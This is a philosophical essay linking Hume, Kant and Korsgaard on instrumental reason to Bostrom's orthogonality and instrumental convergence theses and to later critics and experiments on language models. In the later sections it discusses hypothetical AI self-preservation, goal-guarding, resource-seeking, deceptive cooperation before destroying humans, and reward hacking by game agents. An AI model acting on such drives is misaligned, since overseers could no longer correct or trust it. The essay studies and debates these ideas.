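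Millgram's later essay *Practical Nihilism* describes Korsgaard's strategy as an attack on two fronts. An argument for accepting instrumental reason, rather than no practical reason at all, should also support a fuller kind of practical reason, and an argument against the fuller kind should also count against instrumental reason. The view that practical reason is only instrumental is therefore unstable. But this leads to Korsgaard's view only if we can rule out the possibility that there is no practical reason at all. On the sceptical reading, Hume held that there is none, so someone convinced by Korsgaard's argument could still side with him.

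### Take the means or give up the end

The requirement to take the means can also seem to demand too much. Suppose a ruler intends to stay in power and believes he can do so only if he intends to kill his rival. If everyone who has an end ought to intend the necessary means, he ought to intend the murder. Kant could not accept this, because reason would then require what the moral law forbids.

Thomas Hill proposed in 1973 that Kant's principle tells everyone to take the necessary means "or else give up the end". The ruler can then satisfy it by giving up power. If *E* stands for willing the end, *M* for taking the means and *O* for "ought", the two versions are:

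- Narrow scope: *E* → *O*(*M*). If you will the end, you ought to take the means.
- Wide scope: *O*(*E* → *M*). You ought to make it true that, if you will the end, you take the means.

Many Kant scholars followed Hill, but Schroeder (2005), in *The Hypothetical Imperative?*, argues that Kant held the narrow version. The wide version applies to everyone, whatever their ends, so it looks like a categorical imperative. Yet Kant thought hypothetical imperatives were easy to explain, unlike categorical ones, because they depend on our having an end. His distinction between imperatives for actual ends and those for merely possible ends would also hardly matter if the same requirement applied in both cases.

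Schroeder's reading also explains why Kant later called the expression "problematic imperative" contradictory. On the narrow version, a person who lacks the end is not yet under any imperative. This explanation is clearer than Kant's own, and Schroeder seems to be right about the text.

The ruler is still a problem for the narrow version. Schroeder suggests that, in Kant's sense of "will", nobody can will an immoral end, so the principle never requires immoral means. But then the principle could not apply to Kant's own poisoner, who seems as irrational as a careless physician if he forgets the poison.

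Hill's version handles the poisoner better, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Problems for Wide-Scoping* describes a difficulty with it. If the ruler cannot change either his intention to stay in power or his belief about what it takes, he can comply only by intending the murder. If we ought to do whatever is necessary for something else we ought to do, then he ought to intend the murder. A defender of Hill can reject that last principle, or say that a ruler who cannot give up power is no longer free enough for the requirement to apply.

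Someone who holds the means-only claim can adopt Hill's version, on which the burglar must either fetch the ladder or drop the plan. This avoids much of Korsgaard's argument, because the burglar can violate the requirement and it does not commit her to any particular end. But the requirement applies to her whatever she wants, and Hampton inferred from this that hypothetical imperatives depend on a categorical one and are no less mysterious. If Hampton was right, instrumentalists can no longer dismiss moral requirements just because they are unconditional.

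### Effective agents with bad ends

If Korsgaard is right that there can be no requirement to take the means unless there are also required ends, the means-only claim fails as a theory of what we ought to do. The ends claim fails too, at least if reason can show that someone who rejects the required ends is mistaken. The burglar's plan could then be open to rational criticism even if it were flawless as a means.

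But this would not make her a worse burglar. By Korsgaard's own standard, people must be able to violate a norm about ends, so it must be possible to have ends that reason condemns. To show that people with such ends cannot be highly effective, Korsgaard would also have to show that violating norms about ends makes people worse at finding and taking means. Her argument about agency does not show this, because it rules out someone who never sticks to any end, and a determined poisoner does stick to an end.

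An agent might also be effective without being guided by reason in Korsgaard's sense. She compares making an inference to jumping off a cliff, and merely being caused to have a belief to falling off one. A burglar's beliefs and desires might simply cause her to take the best means every time, without her ever thinking that she ought to. Korsgaard would say that this burglar is not exercising practical reason, but she would steal just as effectively as a burglar who was.

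People with good ends can also lack skill at reaching them, and can take less care over their means than Kant's poisoner did. *Practical Nihilism* points out that for centuries doctors wanted to cure their patients but took little interest in whether their treatments worked. More recently, surgeons kept recommending injections of medical cement for fractured bones after two careful studies had found the injections no better than a placebo.

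## The orthogonality thesis and its debt to this history

A poisoner may be very good at reaching his end even if reason condemns it. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extended this thought from people to every possible agent. He argued that we cannot assume a superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, would share the values we associate with wisdom, such as benevolence and scientific curiosity. He thought it was just as possible to build one whose only final goal was to calculate the decimals of pi as one that valued human welfare, and probably easier.

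### The thesis and its qualifications

Bostrom imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less every point on the graph represents a possible agent. He allows for a few exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for complicated goals. An agent may also need some processing power for its goals to guide its decisions. And an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

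Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly instrumental rationality, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Aristotle called a very similar ability cleverness. He could have agreed that a clever machine might count grains of sand for ever and still denied that the machine was practically wise.

The thesis is a much stronger version of the separability claim. Agathocles and Kant's poisoner suggest that great skill can serve some bad ends, but both are human and want things that humans sometimes want. Bostrom's thesis covers nearly all ends and all levels of intelligence, including levels no human has reached. But he does not claim that reason is unable to criticise ends, or that practical reason is only about means. In a footnote, he limits the thesis to what is logically possible and adds that it might be hard in practice to give a superintelligent machine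 the goal we wanted it to have.

### What Bostrom takes from Hume

Bostrom takes from Hume the motivation claim, that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If the claim is true, an agent could believe that killing people is wrong without being motivated to act on that belief. Bostrom uses this to answer the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would acquire such beliefs and necessarily be motivated by them.

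This rules out one way intelligence could lead to good ends, but not others. Whatever process makes a mind intelligent might also give it desires, as a human upbringing usually does. Bostrom says only that Hume's view undercuts one possible objection to the orthogonality thesis, and he describes three ways the thesis could be true even if the motivation claim is false.

1. Beliefs might sometimes motivate an agent, but it could also have standing desires strong enough to override them.
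2. Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but an agent could be arbitrarily intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.
3. A highly intelligent system might have such an alien constitution that nothing in it corresponded to human beliefs and desires, and its builders might be able to make it pursue any goal.

Even Samuel Clarke could have accepted the first possibility, since he thought passions can corrupt the will. A rationalist could rule it out only by claiming that no desire could withstand moral knowledge in a sufficiently intelligent mind. The third possibility helps Bostrom less, because whether builders could give such a system any goal is very close to the question he is trying to answer.

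Hume argued that Clarke could not prove a connection between moral knowledge and the will in every possible mind. Bostrom does not use this argument, although it comes closer to his subject than any other of Hume's.

### Future Tuesdays and missing faculties

Bostrom writes about intelligence rather than rationality because some philosophers think rationality includes having sensible preferences. He takes an example from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which the British philosopher Derek Parfit imagines a man who cares about the quality of all his future experiences except those that will fall on a Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. But when he plans ahead, he always prefers great suffering on a Tuesday to the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit calls this Future-Tuesday-Indifference and argues that it is irrational.

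Hobbes would have agreed with Parfit, if Abizadeh is right that Hobbes thought a good counts equally whenever it comes. Hume could have found no error of reason in the preference. Bostrom takes no side, because he needs only the weaker point that the man is not necessarily unintelligent. The man may know exactly how much the dentist will hurt him on Tuesday and arrange the appointment efficiently. He will want to cancel when the day arrives, but a good planner could foresee this and choose a dentist who does not allow cancellations.

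Bostrom makes a similar point about morality. Even if there are objective moral facts, and anyone who fully understood them would be motivated to act on them, he says that an agent might reason impeccably about means but lack a faculty it needs to understand those facts. Kant's calculating being, which never suspects that there is a moral law, would be an example.

People often act on their moral beliefs. To predict what they will do, such an agent could learn what they think is wrong, as an anthropologist learns about a taboo without coming to share it. A critic who says the agent would predict people badly would have to show that prediction requires grasping moral truth itself, and not just knowing what people believe.

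### Armstrong's narrower thesis

In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a draft he posted online, Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis. He concedes that Bostrom's version is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be an idiot, and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes the agent five years to check. He then argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

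Armstrong begins with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. He says it would work with any utility function. AIXI could never exist, but we can imagine asking such an agent to design a smaller one that could exist and would pursue the same goal. If the ideal agent could do this, a real agent with that goal is possible.

A reader objected that AIXI, as originally defined, maximises only a reward it receives through its senses, so nobody can simply give it the goal of filling the world with paperclips. Armstrong accepted the correction. The agents that Legg and Hutter used to define intelligence have the same limitation, since their environment supplies their rewards. So AIXI does not make the thesis trivially true, as Armstrong had first suggested, at least for goals about the world outside the agent.

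Armstrong's other main argument is that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal, *G*, that no efficient agent in the real world could have. It would follow that a human society that badly wanted to build an agent with goal *G* would fail, even with a million years and enormous resources, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could produce one. The people in that society also could not pursue *G* efficiently themselves, however much they wanted to. Armstrong finds these consequences extraordinarily hard to believe.

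The point about societies is the most persuasive, because organised groups of people have efficiently pursued many cruel or pointless ends. But Armstrong derives all these consequences from the original denial, so they are not separate evidence against it. A strict enough rationalist would expect every attempt to fail. The argument does show how much such a rationalist has to explain, and it is fair to ask for an example of *G*.

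Armstrong also distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail for machines that people might build. There might be some goals that no superintelligence we could build could have, or all such machines might converge on a few goals. He thinks convergence very unlikely, because it would have to happen even if the designers saw it coming and did everything they could to prevent it. He quotes someone who asked how good a chess computer would have to get before it started feeding the hungry.

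Another reader of the draft was not convinced. The reader suggested that a machine might need a general ability to solve confusing philosophical problems in order to improve itself beyond a certain point, and that this ability might also lead it to particular goals. Which decision theory to use and which final goals to have are both questions about what one ought to do. Armstrong replied that nobody had explained why this ability should lead to any particular goal. That is true, but Korsgaard tries to explain it by arguing that instrumental reason commits us to certain ends. Her argument has serious gaps, which is a reason to doubt that machines with this ability would converge on the same goals, but not to dismiss the possibility.

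### Influence and resemblance

Bostrom mentions Hume but lists none of his works in the references. For the Humean theory of motivation, he cites three recent papers, including one by Michael Smith from 1987. Armstrong's draft does list the *Treatise*. Armstrong calls the orthogonality thesis analogous to Hume's thesis "about the independence of reason and morality", but narrower, because "intelligence" and "final goals" are less normative terms than "reason" and "morality". This describes Hume loosely, since he thought reason plays a large part in moral judgement.

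Neither Bostrom's nor Armstrong's reference list contains anything by Machiavelli, Hobbes or Kant, and Bostrom does not mention them in his text. The documented debt is therefore to Hume, and Bostrom's is mainly to one claim about motivation that later philosophers had revived and refined. Machiavelli's able murderers, Hobbes's prudent man with a design in hand and Kant's poisoner all resemble Bostrom's agents, but the resemblance does not show that he got the idea from these philosophers, and their absence from the reference lists does not rule out indirect influence. Bostrom and Armstrong both draw on a theory of utility whose earlier history includes some of the same ideas, but this would be a much weaker connection than the one with Hume.

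### Hobbes on power and instrumental convergence

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some means are useful for so many final goals that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He credits the idea to two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro. The thesis also closely resembles Hobbes's argument that everyone has reason to want power.

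Hobbes and Bostrom both infer what agents will seek from what would be useful to them, but their agents differ. Hobbes's people want power partly because their desires keep changing and they cannot tell what they will want next. Bostrom's agent tries to keep its final goal from changing, since a machine whose goal is to make paperclips would probably make fewer of them if it had a different goal. Hobbes's laws of nature forbid people to destroy themselves, whereas Bostrom's agent may want to survive only so that it can pursue its goal, and if it can copy itself, it may have little reason to preserve any one copy.

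Hobbes's people also need more power because their rivals could take what they have. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence with no rivals would often want more resources anyway. He gives the example of an agent whose goal is to make just 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and is 99.9% sure they meet the specification. If it could become 99.99% sure by inspecting them again, without sacrificing anything it cares about, inspecting has higher expected utility than stopping. The same is true of the next inspection, and of acquiring the equipment for it. This reasoning applies only to an agent that maximises expected utility. An agent content with a good enough result would stop, as Hobbes's lovers of ease do. Bostrom also grants that gathering resources may not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to do it easily or face equally powerful competitors.

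Bostrom describes a machine that cooperates with people as long as this helps it calculate pi, and destroys them once it expects to calculate more decimals by doing so. It is like a version of Hobbes's Fool who hides his willingness to break agreements and no longer needs confederates.

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) consider machines that do need other agents. In one example, a machine promises to reward a woman, Alice, if she treats it well. Alice foresees that it will gain nothing by rewarding her afterwards, so she treats it badly. The machine would do better, even by the standard of its original goal, if it could visibly change its goals to include keeping its word. Duncan MacIntosh had proposed much the same solution for Gauthier's constrained maximisers. The machine faces the same detection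 problem as those maximisers, because other agents must be able to see that its goals have really changed.

Miller and colleagues use such cases to distinguish a strong orthogonality thesis from a weak one. The strong thesis is that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in every environment, while the weak thesis is that each combination can exist in at least one environment. Their examples count only against the strong thesis. Miller and colleagues suggest that machines competing fiercely with equals might all end up with nearly the same final goal, one suited to influencing other machines, while a machine far more powerful than everyone else could keep whatever goal it started with. If so, a machine's goals would depend partly on the balance of power around it, as just conduct does in Hobbes. But even the goals that competition favoured need not be moral.

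Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains convergence without supposing that machines want power. Aristotle thought that living things have their ends by nature, while people impose ends on the things they make. He also called something hypothetically necessary if an end requires it, as a saw must be made of iron in order to cut. Fourie argues that designers, trainers and users impose ends on AI systems, and that staying switched on or acquiring resources can then become hypothetically necessary. Other behaviour of the same kind may arise by accident, when training, users and infrastructure interact in ways that nobody intended. Fourie concludes that we should expect to manage instrumental goals rather than eliminate them.

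Aristotle's theory of how artefacts work fits the orthogonality thesis well, because people can impose almost any end on an artefact. The thesis draws on this theory but not on his view that practical wisdom requires good character.

### Two senses of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object to what people infer from the thesis. They reconstruct the usual argument that AI could destroy humanity as follows.

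1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true when read charitably, but that "intelligence" then means general intelligence in the first, which is like human intelligence but greater, and instrumental intelligence in the second, the ability to find means to a given goal. An agent with general intelligence could reflect on its goals, as people do. Someone brought up to count grains of sand might come to see that this was a waste of time and do something else. An agent with only instrumental intelligence might be no more dangerous than a chess program, which plays superbly but has no information about the world beyond the board.

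"Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?" says that the orthogonality thesis denies much more than a "(presumed) Kantian thesis" that more intelligent beings would automatically be more ethical. The word "presumed" is apt, since Kant thought that people could be both clever and wicked.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that all intelligence is instrumental, including the ability to reason about ethics. He imagines a machine that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. To decide, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. By that standard, it will nearly always do better to keep its goal. It would change its goal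 if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy it and every paperclip in sight, but offered to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it switched to ecosystems.

This is a good answer to the idea that a machine able to reflect on its goals would inevitably improve them. But it assumes that the machine has a single, stable final goal by which it judges everything else, and Häggström acknowledges that this makes part of his argument circular. People do not seem to reflect this way. Häggström suggests that we change our goals so easily because we are confused about what we want, which may be true of some changes. But the person who gives up counting sand does not seem more confused than before.

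Müller and Cannon also ask why a machine built to win at the board game Go could work out that killing everyone would improve its chances, but not that killing everyone is bad. Häggström replies that intelligent agents avoid false beliefs as well as acquiring true ones. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", and killing everyone doesn't reduce the number of wins, then the belief that killing everyone is bad is false. Hobbes defined good and evil in much the same way. A moral realist, who thinks that some things are bad whatever anyone wants, will say that the machine is using "bad" to mean something else.

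### Moral truths that motivate

Häggström takes this reply seriously. He says his argument would fail if three claims, which he together calls the "Moral Realism Tall Order", were all true: an objectively true morality exists, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that discovers it will act on it. He is sceptical, but he does not think anyone can rule this out. He also points out that the true morality might not favour us. If it required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace human beings with something that could feel more of it.

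Parts of this combination are fairly popular. Dung reports in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that in a 2020 survey, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something has a reason or is motivated to do it. If the two views were independent, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real figure is probably lower.

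Dung argues that internalism would not make a superintelligence moral even if it were true. He considers people who understand morality very well in theory but do not care about it, such as a professor of ethics who gives excellent advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Internalists do not usually deny that such a professor could exist, but they say that she is not making genuine moral judgements when she uses the word "ought". In the same way, a machine might say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone. An internalist would conclude only that the machine had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

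This is convincing if internalism is only a view about what counts as a moral judgement. But Clarke thought that moral understanding directs the will, and Häggström's tall order includes a similar condition. To answer Clarke, Dung must also claim that the professor lacks a motive, not knowledge. If she lacked knowledge, greater intelligence might supply it.

### Whether intelligence requires values

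The cyberneticist Francis Heylighen (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence and values on different grounds. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that they evolved together in living things. An animal that tastes something bitter spits it out and so avoids being poisoned. The taste is both a bad experience and a prediction that the food may be harmful. Perception works similarly. Animals notice dangers and opportunities and ignore most of what is around them.

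Heylighen thinks that any intelligence in the real world needs values of this kind to judge what is relevant. If a chess player has about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are about 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> possible games, far too many to examine. The real world offers many more possibilities. A machine that considered every possible plan for making paperclips, and every obstacle from termites to meteorites, would never finish. Heylighen concludes that a machine devoted to a single goal could not be very intelligent, and that agents would not converge on goals such as removing every obstacle.

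Heylighen is right that an intelligent agent must be able to ignore what does not matter, but what matters depends on the goal. The physician and the poisoner both pay attention to the dose and ignore the colour of the bottle. Müller and Cannon mention game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which play far better than any human being and have only the goal of winning. Heylighen would object that chess and Go are much simpler than the world, but these programs at least show that a system can learn what is relevant to a single goal. Bostrom's agent could also be dangerous even if it removed only the most obvious obstacles.

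Heylighen thinks that large language models in particular, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, absorb human values along with human knowledge, because they learn to continue human writing in plausible ways. Asked to design a paperclip factory, such a model would not suggest using human flesh, because hardly anything in its training would make this a plausible continuation. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis "does not apply" to language models. But even if this is true of every language model so far, it only describes what one method of training produces, and doesn't show that an equally intelligent machine could not have other goals.

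### What training tends to produce

People who discuss the orthogonality thesis often shift between claims about what kinds of mind are possible and claims about what kinds we are likely to build. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this shift exaggerates the chance of hostile AI. Armstrong had seen the difference. He expected the range of likely goals to narrow as we learned how developers build AI and what they want from it, until we could say that the first superintelligent machines would have some particular goals, whether or not their designers intended them.

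The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that intelligence and moral sensitivity may tend to develop together. As Dung explains, Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths and argues that learning to respond to a situation's moral features may depend on learning to respond to its other features, and vice versa. If he is right, a machine without moral sensitivity might be worse at solving problems in general. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, but it would make immoral superintelligence less likely. Dung replies that a machine might be extremely good at answering moral questions and still not care about the answers.

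Dung finds some evidence in reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a reward, that goals and skill are independent. Developers can choose almost any reward, provided that the system receives it often enough to learn. Some systems trained to play video games learned to collect points by going round in circles for ever, and did this very competently instead of playing the game as intended. These systems are skilful at something pointless, so they illustrate the separability claim on a small scale. Dung leaves open whether developers would have an equally wide choice of rewards when training a system to solve a wide range of difficult real-world problems.

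Earlier experiments had found that training a language model to behave badly in one kind of task could make it behave badly in many others. In *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether good behaviour spreads in the same way. They started with Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, and trained it to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. They then wrote four sets of principles. One was consequentialist, one was based on Kant's ethics and one on Aristotle's account of the virtues. The last drew on Aristotle's account of people fit only to serve others, and told the model to defer to humans.

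For each set of principles, another model criticised and rewrote answers to harmful requests. Del Pinal and colleagues trained a separate copy of the small model on 1,000 examples, half ordinary helpful answers and half rewritten ones. The rewritten answers covered many kinds of harm for some copies, and only harassment or only illegal acts for others. For the narrower sets, the experimenters removed any examples that also belonged to a category reserved for testing.

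Before this training, the model gave unsafe responses to more than 90% of the test requests. After it, even the worst of the narrowly trained copies gave unsafe responses about 56 percentage points less often. The copies also partly adopted the outlook behind their training. Del Pinal and colleagues asked each copy whether it would endorse 360 statements typical of the different outlooks, and scored out of 8 how well its answers matched the outlook it was trained on. Among the narrowly trained copies, the Kantian and Aristotelian ones scored 8, the consequentialist one 7 and the deferential one 5. The Aristotelian score is weak evidence that the training changed the model's outlook, because the model already tended to agree with those statements.

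These results support part of Heylighen's account. A model seems to learn whole outlooks from human writing, so that a little training on harassment can bring out a more general character. But the results count against his view that language models give ethical answers by default. This model had learned from a great deal of human writing and still helped with most of the harmful requests until the experimenters trained it not to.

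The experiment cannot show whether nearly any goal could be combined with nearly any level of intelligence. Del Pinal and colleagues varied the values but used the same small model throughout, so they did not test what happens to values as intelligence increases. They tried four outlooks that people have written about at length, none of them anything like a desire to count sand. A model can also endorse a Kantian statement without having a Kantian final end. Even if every trained model turned out to be kind, this might be because they all learned from human writing or because their developers all wanted kind models. Someone who thinks a highly intelligent sand-counter is impossible would still have to explain what would prevent it from existing.
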